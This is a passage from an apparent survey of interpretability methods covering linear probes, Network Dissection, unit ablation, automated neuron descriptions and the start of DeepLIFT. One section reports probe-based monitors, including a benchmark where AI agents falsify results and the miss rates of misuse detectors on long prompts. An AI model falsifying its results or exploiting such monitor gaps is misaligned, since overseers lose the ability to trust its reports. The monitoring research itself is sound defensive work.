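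In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from the patch of a single object with over 90% accuracy, but replacing that patch's activations did not change the answer, probably because the summary token had already received the information it used. In the middle layers, the probe read the count poorly from the same patches, but when Huang and Chang copied one object's activations from an image with two objects into an image with only that object, the answer changed from one to two. Copying moves everything stored at the patch, so something other than the count may have changed the answer. In images with more objects, the copied activations often raised the answer only part of the way to the source image's count.

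Even a perfectly accurate probe can therefore fail to show where a computation happens. According to *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on the image-and-text model Chameleon-7B made no mistakes at any of the model's 32 layers, but interventions had an effect in only part of the network.

Other experiments add the probe's direction to the activations. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, fitted probes to predict when seven fairly small language models would answer trivia questions wrongly. The best probe for each model had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.73. They then pushed the activations along the direction that separated right from wrong answers, at six strengths, and corrected no wrong answers. The models may still use the direction, because Roy and colleagues tried only one layer and one position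 per model, and a signal that an answer will be wrong need not contain the right answer.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe direction for truth that affected behaviour, to find which parts of it mattered. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer factual questions deceptively with "True" or "False". They then split its activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Deleting these shared features changed 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many they deleted. Deleting features that mattered only for the probe changed 6%, and deleting random ones changed 1%.

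Part of this gap is expected because Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared features partly for their effect on the answer. When they ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the figures were closer, at 12% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones.

Ravichander and colleagues expected negative results from removing a property to be more informative than positive ones. If a network does its task equally well without the property, it didn't need it, whereas a drop in performance has several possible causes. The two outcomes of each test support different conclusions:

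| Test | If positive | If negative |
|---|---|---|
| Does a probe beat both control labels and an untrained network? | Training has made the property, or something correlated with it, easier to read linearly. | A linear probe could not find the property with this much data. The network may still use it in another form. |
| Does erasing the property change the output more than a random deletion? | The network uses something in the erased directions, perhaps only a correlated feature. | The network doesn't need the property in linear form at this point. It may have used it earlier, or it may hold it elsewhere. |
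| Does adding the direction, or switching the property's value, change the output as expected? | The direction can control the output. The network may not normally rely on it. | Very little, because the layer, position or strength may have been wrong. |

### Probes as detectors

Whether a network uses a property matters less when a probe is only meant to detect something. A probe for harmful requests has to classify new requests correctly, and a reliable correlation is enough for that. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests for deception by AI agents built on Google's Gemini, but its probes read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processes transcripts of what the agents did. Such a probe can flag a falsified result without revealing anything about the internal state of the agent that falsified it.

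The probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979, where 1 is perfect. AUROC summarizes performance across all alarm thresholds, but people who run a monitor have to choose one that produces few false alarms. With false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 57% of the transcripts with falsification, and with false alarms on 1%, it caught only 19%.

Correlations can also fail to hold when the data change. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They fitted the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on long ones too, some with about a million tokens. They also asked Gemini 2.5 Flash itself to classify the prompts from their text.

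| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| Selected non-linear probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

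The first probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, so a short harmful request barely changes the result among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. The second takes the maximum of a running average, which detects the request but gives a long harmless prompt many more chances to trigger a false alarm. The selected probe transforms the activations with a small network, computes a weighted average of the scores in each ten-token window, and takes the highest average. It flagged 6.7% of legitimate security questions that resembled attacks.

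Even flagging only 0.7% of harmless short prompts produces 7,000 false alarms per million. When Kramár and colleagues set the threshold, they weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

The main advantage of probes is that they need little compute. The monitored model has already computed the activations, so running the selected probe takes less than a ten-thousandth of the compute needed to run Gemini 2.5 Flash on the prompt. Combining the two gave a lower overall error than using either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. In the combined system, the probe classified the clear cases and passed about 8% of prompts to the language model. Google used these findings to deploy probes against misuse in its public Gemini products.

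For the five largest models that Roy and colleagues tested, the probability a model assigned to its own answer predicted errors better than a probe did. For Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC was 0.75 for this probability and 0.67 for the probe. However, the probe could give a warning before the model had written anything. Sparse-autoencoder features haven't clearly improved detection. Tiwari and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues in which these features did not consistently beat probes fitted without them.

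In November 2026, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) still described probes as not widely adopted. It attributes this partly to the difficulty of distinguishing between defending a computer system and attacking one, and partly to the work of building probes into the software that runs language models. *Undercurrent* (2026) presents a tool for building probes into this software, which processes many users' requests in the same pass. The tool therefore has to track which activations belong to which request before a probe can score them.

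## Network Dissection: naming what single units respond to

Network Dissection takes one unit and searches a long list of concepts for the one that best matches the unit's activations, whereas a linear probe starts with a property and looks for it in all the units of a layer at once. Previously, people had named units by looking at the images that activated them most strongly. This had revealed a unit for table lamps in a network trained to recognize places, but it was too slow for networks with thousands of units. Bau and colleagues automated the naming and gave each name a score, then used the scores to test whether it makes sense to name single units at all.

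### From a feature map to a name

The concepts come from Broden, a collection that Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing sets of labelled images. It covers 1,197 concepts, including hundreds of objects, scenes and parts of objects, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. For most concepts, the labels mark the exact pixels where the concept appears, but scene and texture labels apply to the whole image. One pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". The number of example images ranges from an average of 38 per scene to 59,250 per colour.

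Network Dissection runs every Broden image through the network and saves each unit's feature maps. For each unit, it sets a threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at 0.5% of locations across all the images. It then enlarges the feature maps to the size of the concept labels, interpolating between grid points. A unit "fires" on every pixel where its enlarged map reaches the threshold.

For each concept, the method then compares the pixels where the unit fires, *M*, with the pixels that have the concept's label, *L*. The score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

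IoU = (pixels in both *M* and *L*) / (pixels in *M*, *L* or both)

The method sums the intersection and union counts over the whole collection before dividing. It leaves out images that have no labels of the concept's type. An image from the texture collection, for example, may show a lamp that nobody labelled, and a unit's response to that lamp would wrongly count as a mistake. If a unit's best IoU is above 0.04, Bau and colleagues call the unit a detector for that concept.

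Suppose a unit fires on 2,000 pixels, the label "lamp" covers 10,000, and the two areas share 600. Together they cover 2,000 + 10,000 − 600 = 11,400 pixels, so the IoU is 600/11,400, or about 0.053. The unit counts as a lamp detector, although 70% of the pixels it fires on are outside lamps and it misses 94% of the lamp pixels.

The unit's 600 pixels of overlap with the lamps are still far more than chance would produce. If 2,000 pixels are 0.5% of the total, there are 400,000 pixels and lamps cover 2.5% of them, so a unit that fired at random would overlap the lamps by about 50 pixels. Even if all 2,000 pixels lay on lamps, the IoU would be only 0.2, because the lamps cover five times the area. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the study, reports that the best detectors for buses and aeroplanes scored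 above 0.25.

The choice of 0.5% therefore affects which names units receive. A unit that fires on only 0.5% of pixels can't reach an IoU of 0.04 with a concept that covers more than an eighth of them. When Zhou and colleagues loosened the threshold, more units received the names of colours and textures. One unit that had matched paintings and another that had matched horses both became detectors for "brown". The names describe what a unit responds to most strongly, which may differ from what it responds to in general. Moving the IoU cut-off of 0.04 changes how many detectors every network has, but Bau and colleagues report that the ranking of the networks stays the same.

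Later work mostly supports IoU as a score. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compared 18 ways to score a unit's label. They checked whether each score fell when they made a correct concept too narrow, by deleting half of its labels at random, or too broad, by adding extra ones. IoU was one of only five scores that passed both tests. But a unit can respond to a concept and still have a low IoU for it. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) describes a unit for which "ocean" had an IoU of 0, although ocean photographs were among the images that activated it most.

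### Checking the names with people

Bau and colleagues tested the method's names for units on AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5), trained on Places205. This dataset contains 2.4 million photographs in 205 categories of scene, such as kitchens and coasts. People had already written short descriptions of the network's units, and the test covered only units whose descriptions other people had accepted. Raters saw 15 images with the regions of highest activation highlighted, and decided whether a phrase described most of them. They didn't know whether a person or the method had supplied the phrase.

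| AlexNet layer | Units that people could describe | Human labels judged descriptive | Network Dissection labels judged descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The method did best at conv5, but its 71% there applies to 194 units, which makes about 138, just over half of the layer. Its scene labels at conv5 did slightly better than the human ones (86% against 81%), while its texture labels did much worse (39% against 96%). At conv1, Broden's colours and textures often weren't enough to describe what the units responded to. Some disagreements are a matter of viewpoint, as with a conv4 unit that people labelled "horizontal lines" and the method labelled "crosswalk".

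These ratings can't show whether a name is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a unit that fires on two dogs and a cat, but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. Raters who see only the three images that activate the unit would accept "animal" as readily as "pet". IoU is 1 for "pet" but 0.5 for "animal", because it also counts the animals that didn't activate the unit. The ratings measure how well a name fits a unit's strongest responses, so the lamp detector in the example might pass easily if its 15 strongest images all showed lamps.

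### Rotating the units

Even an accurate name for a unit may reveal little about the network. The unit is one of many directions in which a layer's activations can vary, and perhaps any other direction would match a concept just as well. Bau and colleagues took this as their default hypothesis because Christian Szegedy and colleagues had reported in 2013 that single units were no easier to interpret than random combinations of units. The alternative hypothesis was that directions rarely match concepts by chance, and that training leads the network to a special set of directions, which are its units.

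They tested the two hypotheses by rotating a layer. Suppose one unit, *x*, responds to lamps and another, *y*, responds to sky. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with two mixtures:

*u* = (*x* + *y*)/√2

*v* = (*y* − *x*)/√2

A lamp with activations (1, 0) becomes (0.71, −0.71), and a patch of sky with activations (0, 1) becomes (0.71, 0.71). The mixture *u* has the same activation for both, so it no longer detects either, although *v* still responds most to sky. Yet the rotation loses no information. The next layer or a linear probe could recover the lamp signal as (*u* − *v*)/√2.

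Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation *Q* to all 256 units of AlexNet's conv5, so that each new unit was a mixture of all the old ones, and ran Network Dissection on the result. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. If concepts matched most directions equally well, the number should have stayed about the same, though the concepts might have differed. When they applied the rotation gradually, the number declined as the rotation grew.

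The rotation does not have to affect classification. If *f*(*x*) is the output of conv5 for an image *x*, and *g* is the rest of the network, the original output is *g*(*f*(*x*)). A second network can take the rotated activations *r* = *Qf*(*x*) and compute *g*(*Qᵀr*), where *Qᵀ* reverses the rotation. Its output is identical to the original network's for every image. Zhou and colleagues also retrained the later layers of a copy that classified 50.3% of images correctly. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with rotated ones. They repeated the full rotation ten times on two copies of AlexNet, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the number of concepts dropped in both.

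The result contradicts the hypothesis that any direction would be as interpretable as a single unit. It also counts against the strongest form of the complaint about entangled features, because ordinary training kept these concepts more separate than chance would, even though the loss did not reward separation. But random directions are a weak baseline. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* describes a 2023 method that searches for a better rotation instead of drawing one at random. Intermediate layers were more interpretable in the rotated basis than in their original units.

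The earlier comparison may have found no difference because of how researchers judged the directions. For some concepts, such as heads, Zhou and colleagues found that the images that most strongly activated a rotated unit still looked very consistent, but its IoU over the whole collection was lower than the original unit's. A person who looked only at those images could easily miss the difference.

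### Why training favours the units

The likely cause is the activation function. A ReLU acts on each unit separately, so mixing the units before this step changes the result. Reordering the units or multiplying each by a positive number has no such effect, because the next layer can compensate exactly. Elhage and colleagues include convolutional units among those an activation function singles out in this way. Bird (2025) found in *The Spotlight Resonance Method* that activations tend to line up with the directions the activation function favours, which are not always the units themselves.

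*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) tested this explanation by repeating the rotation experiment on newer networks. In an ordinary ResNet-50, rotation again reduced the number of interpretable units. The researchers also trained a version without the ReLU at the end of each block, which still classified 76.1% of ImageNet images correctly. Before rotation, this version had detectors for far fewer concepts, and rotation did not reduce its number of interpretable units. In ConvNeXt, a more recent design that also lacks an activation function at that point, rotation increased the number. A researcher who applies Network Dissection to such a layer has no reason to prefer its units over random directions.

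Researchers can also test for special directions without concept labels, by training two networks separately and checking whether their units match. If the directions were arbitrary, each network would learn different ones. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports that copies of a small image classifier, trained from different random starting weights, matched significantly better unit by unit than after a random rotation.

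In language models the effect is much weaker. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, compared 12 models using the activations that each block passes to the next. They paired each unit of one model with the most similar unit of another and measured the correlation on new sentences. The correlation averaged 0.27 for the original units and 0.25 after a random rotation. This small difference appeared in every pair of models. Single units also matched linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, somewhat better than rotated ones did.

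The best-matching rotation did much better than the original units in all these comparisons, so most of what the models share does not align with single units. De Varda and colleagues cite related work showing that units in convolutional image networks come much closer to the best rotation. Their own study used activations with no activation function applied to each unit, so the ReLU explanation does not directly apply. The preference for units was close to zero before training and grew during it. One possible cause is Adam, a common training procedure that scales each weight's update separately.

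### What affects the number of detectors

Bau and colleagues also compared layers and networks by counting the distinct concepts that had at least one detector. In AlexNet, colours and textures dominated the first two layers, while most detectors for objects and parts appeared in conv5. In the extended study, ResNet had the most concepts in its last convolutional layer, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Bau and colleagues suggest that deeper networks allow more interpretable units, but the networks also differ in width. A layer with more units has more chances to match a concept, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the count may favour large networks. When they divided the count by the number of units, VGG ranked first.

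Widening a layer can by itself increase the number of concepts its units respond to, up to a point. Bau and colleagues tripled the number of conv5 units in AlexNet from 256 to 768 and replaced the fully connected layers with a simpler output stage. Accuracy fell by about half a percentage point, but the number of concepts rose considerably. Using 1,024 or 2,048 units did not raise the number much further. They suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that more would not help it classify scenes.

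The effect of the training task is clearer, because the researchers varied it while keeping the architecture fixed. Networks trained on scenes had more detectors than networks trained on ImageNet's objects. This makes sense if a network recognizes a scene partly from the objects in it, such as a bed in a bedroom. Bau and colleagues also examined self-supervised networks, which learn from tasks that need no human labels, such as putting the shuffled pieces of an image back in order. These networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, since it never received colour as input.

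Other comparisons used AlexNet trained on Places205 with one change at a time:

| Change to training | Classification accuracy | Effect on detectors |
|---|---|---|
| None, or only new random starting weights | About 50.0% | Similar number each time |
| No dropout (dropout switches off random units during training) | 49.2% | More for textures, fewer for objects |
| Batch normalization in every convolutional layer | 50.5% | Far fewer |

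Batch normalization rescales each unit's activations during training, using their average and spread over a batch of examples. Bau and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that this makes it easier for the network to rotate its directions as it learns, which would have an effect like that of the random rotation. A network with batch normalization can still have many detectors, since ResNet uses it and came first in the comparison of architectures.

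The concept a unit detects can change as training continues. Zhou and colleagues followed one conv5 unit that responded to roads before it became a car detector. When they took a network trained on ImageNet and trained it further on scenes, 139 of its 256 conv5 units kept their concept. Among the rest, a detector for white dogs became one for waterfalls. Many of the units that changed kept a similar preference for shape, texture or colour, so a unit's label can change more than the visual pattern it responds to.

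Networks with more detectors tend to perform better on new tasks, but the evidence is hard to interpret. Bau and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to the last convolutional layer of several networks to recognize actions in photographs. Networks with more object detectors generally did better, but the networks trained on human labels and the self-supervised ones formed two separate groups, so much of the correlation may come from the difference between the groups. The most accurate network, a ResNet trained on ImageNet, had fewer object detectors than the same design trained on scenes. The rotation experiment also showed that a layer can lose most of its detectors without losing any accuracy.

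Zhou and colleagues also used the names to explain individual predictions. They multiplied each unit's total activation by its weight in the linear classifier, then looked up the names of the units that contributed most. When the classifier labelled a photograph of someone gardening "cutting vegetables", one of the main contributors was a table unit that had fired on the ground. Such explanations depend on the names being accurate, but a unit that meets the 0.04 standard for a name may still fire mostly on something else.

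### Concepts and units the method misses

The method misses some concepts because they are hard to name and not in Broden. Zhou and colleagues give the corner of a room as an example. A unit may also be more specific than any label. One that responds only to the legs of wooden stools will cover so little of the area labelled "chair" that it may not count as a detector. A low count of detectors can therefore mean either that a layer has few interpretable units or that Broden lacks labels for what its units respond to.

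The method also misses concepts that several units represent together, because it scores each unit separately. Bau and colleagues knew that such shared representations were common, but chose single units to measure how far a network had separated its concepts. An enlarged feature map may also be a few pixels out of line with the image, which can lower the scores.

Finally, each unit gets only one name, even if several concepts pass the cut-off. In GoogLeNet, one unit responded to both horses and dogs, and another to white ellipsoids and jets. In the lamp example, the unit would still be named "lamp" even if all 1,400 pixels where it fired outside the lamps belonged to a second concept.

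## Whether a single unit is the right thing to name

Calling a unit a "lamp detector" suggests that it responds to little besides lamps and that the network stores its information about lamps in that unit. Researchers began testing both assumptions soon after Network Dissection appeared.

### One concept across many units

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) compared the best single unit for each concept with a weighted combination of all the units in its layer, using Broden's images and an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. For each of the 682 concepts with pixel labels, they chose the unit with the highest IoU on one set of images and scored it on another. For the combination, they fitted what amounts to a linear probe for pixels, with one weight per unit. They added up the weighted maps of where each unit fired and marked every pixel with a positive total.

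On average, the combinations did better than the best single unit. In conv5, they matched or beat it for 75.7% of concepts at marking pixels, and for 88.1% at deciding whether an image contained the concept. A combination can always copy the best unit by giving every other unit a weight of zero, so it can do worse only if the fitting goes wrong. Fong and Vedaldi found that the combinations did worse mostly on concepts with very few example images, or on objects that covered less than 1% of the picture.

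A modest number of units was often enough. Accuracy in detecting whether a concept was present levelled off at about 15 of conv5's 256 units for scenes, and by 50 for most other types of concept. For marking a concept's pixels, 8 units were enough for materials and parts of objects and 16 for whole objects, but colours needed 128.

The gains were largest in self-supervised networks, where combinations scored five to six times as high as single units, compared with two to four times in networks trained on human labels. Network Dissection had found few object detectors in self-supervised networks, but some of the concepts that seemed missing were probably spread over several units. As with any probe, though, the network itself may not combine the units the way the probe does.

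Fong and Vedaldi also found single units that matched several concepts. One conv5 unit responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. In conv1, about 15% of the units were each the best match for 20 or more concepts, but concepts outnumber units in that layer by more than ten to one, so some sharing was inevitable.

### Longer names for a unit

A unit that responds to sheep, horses and cows may have learned a broader concept that Broden lacks, while other units may respond to unrelated things. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, tried to tell these cases apart by replacing the one-word name with a logical formula built from AND, OR and NOT.

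Suppose a unit fires on 2,000 pixels, 900 of them on horses and 800 on dogs, and each animal covers 4,000 pixels in the whole collection. The IoU is 0.18 for "horse" and 0.15 for "dog", but 0.20 for "horse OR dog". There are too many formulas to try them all, so the method keeps the ten best single concepts, extends each with one more concept in every possible way, keeps the ten best results and repeats.

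Mu and Andreas applied this to the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. Mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. One unit whose best single label was "bullring" responded to sports fields in general, except football fields, and describing it that way raised its IoU from 0.05 to 0.17.

Part of the improvement from longer formulas is automatic, because they have more freedom to fit. The search may also miss the best formula, as *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out, but checking every formula in this setting would take 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations. The formulas also describe only a unit's highest activations, so *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) divides each unit's activations into several ranges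 and looks for a formula for each.

Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 units by hand and judged 31% to be polysemantic. Of the other 88, 50 had formulas made of related words, such as kinds of tower, and 10 detected a narrower version of a labelled concept, such as water that isn't blue. The remaining 28 responded to a visual pattern that Broden has no label for. For example, a unit with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" detected vertical rails. An inspector who didn't notice the rails would probably call that unit polysemantic, so the 31% figure depends on how good the inspector is at spotting shared patterns. It could also be too low, since a unit may respond to further concepts below the threshold.

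A unit that is easy to name doesn't necessarily help the network's accuracy. In the scene classifier, the higher a unit's IoU, the more often the network tended to be right when that unit was active (a correlation of 0.31). In a network that judged whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was −0.60. The easiest units to describe in that network had learned crude shortcuts, such as treating "sleeping" in the second sentence as a sign of contradiction.

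### Switching units off

An IoU score, like a probe's accuracy, doesn't show that later layers use what the unit detects. Researchers can test this by setting the unit's activation to zero for every image and measuring what changes, which they call ablation. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used ablation to ask whether units that favour one class matter more than others. They measured a unit's selectivity as

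(*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*)

where *a* is its mean activation for the class it responds to most, and *b* its mean activation for all other classes. A unit that averages 6 for dogs and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5.

Selective units were no more important than unselective ones. In a network trained on MNIST, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers. Selective units were also no more important in a ResNet trained on ImageNet. Batch normalization, which had sharply reduced the number of detectors in Network Dissection, made units less selective and networks more robust to losing many units.

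These results concern selectivity for classes, and Morcos and colleagues note that they did not test selectivity for other features, such as snow. Removing one unit at a time can also underestimate its role. If two units both detect snow, the network may lose either one without harm. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that relying on single-unit ablation may explain why several such studies reached conflicting results. The stage of training may matter too, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity was important for learning early in training.

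In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a VGG-16 classifier that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. For each kind, they ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one harmed the network's ability to tell that scene from all others. The top four units for ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing those four lowered the accuracy for ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0% (guessing would give 50%).

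| Units left in the layer | Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Other scenes followed the same pattern. Removing each scene's 20 most important units reduced accuracy to 53.0% on average. This may help explain the earlier negative result, because Morcos and colleagues measured the loss over all classes together, and a unit can be vital for recognizing ski resorts while barely affecting that total.

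In the ski resort experiment, Bau and colleagues chose units by how much removing them hurt accuracy and looked up the labels afterwards, so the experiment doesn't directly test the labels. However, they found that units important to many classes tended to have higher IoU scores. Their experiments on image generators were a better test because they chose those units by label.

A generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture. Bau and colleagues switched off the 20 units with the highest IoU for "tree" in a generator trained on photographs of churches. The number of tree pixels fell by 53.3% over 10,000 pictures. The buildings stayed, and the generator drew walls and windows where the trees had hidden them. They also forced 20 "door" units to high activations at chosen places. Doors appeared on buildings, most easily where there was already a window, and in a size and style that suited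 the building. Doors almost never appeared in trees or in the sky.

Units could also have a high IoU for "tree" if they were active where trees appear but did not help draw them. The ablation rules this out for the group of 20, and its effect was fairly specific, since the buildings stayed intact. But almost half of the tree pixels remained, so other units must also contribute to trees. A single unit represents a concept even less completely. One unit labelled as detecting parts of windows was inactive in many pictures with large windows.

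### Descriptions without a fixed list

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, replaced Network Dissection's concept labels with CLIP, a model that was trained on pairs of images and texts and can score how well any text fits any image. They ran unlabelled images through the network and recorded each unit's average activation for each image. They used CLIP to score the same images against 20,000 common English words. They then gave each unit the word that best fitted the images that activated it strongly, penalising words that fit most images.

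The last layer of a classifier allows an objective check, because each unit there stands for a known class. For 267 of these units in a scene classifier, CLIP-Dissect found the exact class name 58% of the time and Network Dissection 44%, using the same list of concepts. For 500 randomly chosen units, evaluators considered CLIP-Dissect's descriptions a good match 65.5% of the time on average. CLIP-Dissect still needs a word list, though a much longer one, and it ignores where in the image a unit fires.

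*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, a system that generates its own phrases to describe units. It was trained on more than 50,000 human descriptions. According to *DeViL* (2023), people wrote these after seeing the regions that most activated a unit in its top 15 images. MILAN's phrases can omit signs that a unit is polysemantic. For a unit that a person had described as "heads and balloons", MILAN generated "Faces of things", and for "fruit, insects, food" it generated "Food".

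### Scoring a description by its predictions

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to text. They showed GPT-4 passages along with a unit's activation at each token, and GPT-4 wrote a short description of the unit. GPT-4 then used the description to predict the unit's activations on a set of passages, and the description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. OpenAI published descriptions of all 307,200 units in its older model GPT-2 XL, but acknowledged that people wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did.

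The score depends heavily on the choice of passages. Half of them contained the unit's strongest activations and the rest were random. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) shows how a wrong description can pass. Suppose a unit fires only on "2000", but GPT-4 describes it as responding to "2000" and "2001". The mistake shows up only if at least one of the five random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand contains it, the chance of catching the mistake is about 0.5%, so the description will almost always get a perfect score.

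Huang and colleagues checked 300 descriptions that scored at least 0.8, which put their units in the top 0.6%. For each description, they had another language model write sentences containing words that fitted it, and they searched a large body of text for words that activated the unit. The units fired on only 64% of the words that fitted their descriptions, and the descriptions covered only 50% of the words that activated the units. One unit described as responding to days of the week did not fire on "Thursday". Among these 300, descriptions with higher scores from GPT-4 did not do better on these tests.

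They also fitted linear probes to groups of units to predict whether a word fitted a description, and scored them by F1, which combines the two percentages above into one number between 0 and 1. A probe on the described unit scored 0.60, and a probe on one random unit scored 0.29. With 16 units, the gap almost closed, to 0.73 for the units with the most relevant descriptions and 0.69 for random ones. Both scores are only slightly above the 0.67 that answering "yes" every time would get if half of the words fitted. The comparison suggests that the descriptions helped little in finding where a concept was stored. Replacing a unit's activation with its value from another sentence also had little or no effect on the model's answers.

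The bias towards overly broad descriptions comes from how the examples are sampled, not from the correlation itself. When Oikarinen and colleagues made a correct concept too broad, the correlation fell for 99.9% of units with ordinary sampling, but for only 60% with Bills and colleagues' mixture of top and random examples. Human raters show a similar bias when they see only a unit's strongest images.

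### Larger and newer models

A larger network has more units, so each unit might represent fewer features. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this on 767 units from nine image networks with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters. People studied images that activated a unit strongly or weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. They were right about 80% of the time for every network, and did no better on any of the others than on GoogLeNet, the smallest and oldest. On two of the networks, accuracy dropped sharply when the new images were only slightly less extreme, so people had mostly understood the units' strongest responses.

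*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) found a flaw in this test. It replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People should then have been guessing, but they still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, probably by ruling out the image that resembled the weak examples. The original study had ranked the ResNet slightly higher (83% against 80%), but measured from these baselines, the transformer scored higher. Small differences between networks in the 2023 study therefore mean little, though that study still gives no sign of a large benefit from scale.

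Colin and colleagues compared models using features from sparse autoencoders because they considered single units too often polysemantic. People clicked where they expected a feature to be active in a new image, and their accuracy was scored on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. A transformer trained on human labels scored 86, while four newer general-purpose models of about the same size scored between 71 and 80. Performance on other tasks did not predict a model's score, although six models are few for finding such a pattern. The test did not use individual units, so the results can't show whether the models' units have become harder to name.

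### What is left of one unit, one concept

Units that matched a concept well on their own also tended to get large weights in Fong and Vedaldi's combinations, and in conv5 this correlation was significant for 82% of the concepts. So in convolutional image networks, a unit's name is often a useful clue to which units represent a concept together, and the tree and door experiments show that such a group can control what a network draws. Both parts of the stronger claim, that one unit holds a whole concept and that it holds nothing else, have failed. For language models the evidence is weaker still, since even the best-scoring descriptions of GPT-2 XL's units predicted poorly when a unit would fire.

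## DeepLIFT: dividing an output among the parts of the input

A researcher can use DeepLIFT without naming any units. The method takes one input and one output, such as a photograph and the network's score for "dog", and gives each part of the input an attribution score. The attribution scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the photograph and a neutral reference input.

### Why gradients can miss what matters

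Before DeepLIFT, researchers mostly scored the parts of an input in two ways. They took the gradient of the output with respect to each part, or they changed one part at a time and ran the network again. Shrikumar and colleagues show that both can fail on a very small network:

*y* = 1 − max(0, 1 − *i₁* − *i₂*)

Suppose *i₁* is 1 if a DNA sequence contains one copy of a pattern, and *i₂* is 1 if it contains a second copy. The output is 1 − ReLU(1 − *i₁* − *i₂*), which is 0 without any copies and 1 with either or both. When both copies are present, 1 − *i₁* − *i₂* is −1, which the ReLU turns into zero. A slight change to either input leaves it at zero, so both gradients are zero. Removing one copy makes no difference either, because the other is enough to keep the output at 1. Taking gradients and removing one copy at a time therefore both give each copy a score of zero, although removing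 both would lower the output to 0. The output is saturated, meaning that it has already reached its maximum.

Gradients also jump at thresholds. Take a unit that computes max(0, *x* − 10), and a common method called gradient × input, which multiplies each gradient by the value of the input. At *x* = 9.9 the score is 0. At *x* = 10.1 the gradient is 1, so the score leaps to 10.1, even though the unit's activation is only 0.1. (The constant gets a score of −10, which makes up the difference.)

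### Differences, multipliers and the chain rule

To use DeepLIFT, a researcher runs the network on both the reference input and the real input, and records every unit's activation each time. For any unit or output *t*, the difference from reference is Δ*t* = *t* − *t*⁰, where *t*⁰ is its value for the reference input. DeepLIFT divides this difference among the inputs *x₁* to *xₙ* that determine *t*. Their contributions, *C*, have to add up to the whole difference:

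*C*(*x₁*, *t*) + … + *C*(*xₙ*, *t*) = Δ*t*

Dividing a contribution by the input's own difference gives a multiplier:

*m*(*x*, *t*) = *C*(*x*, *t*) / Δ*x*

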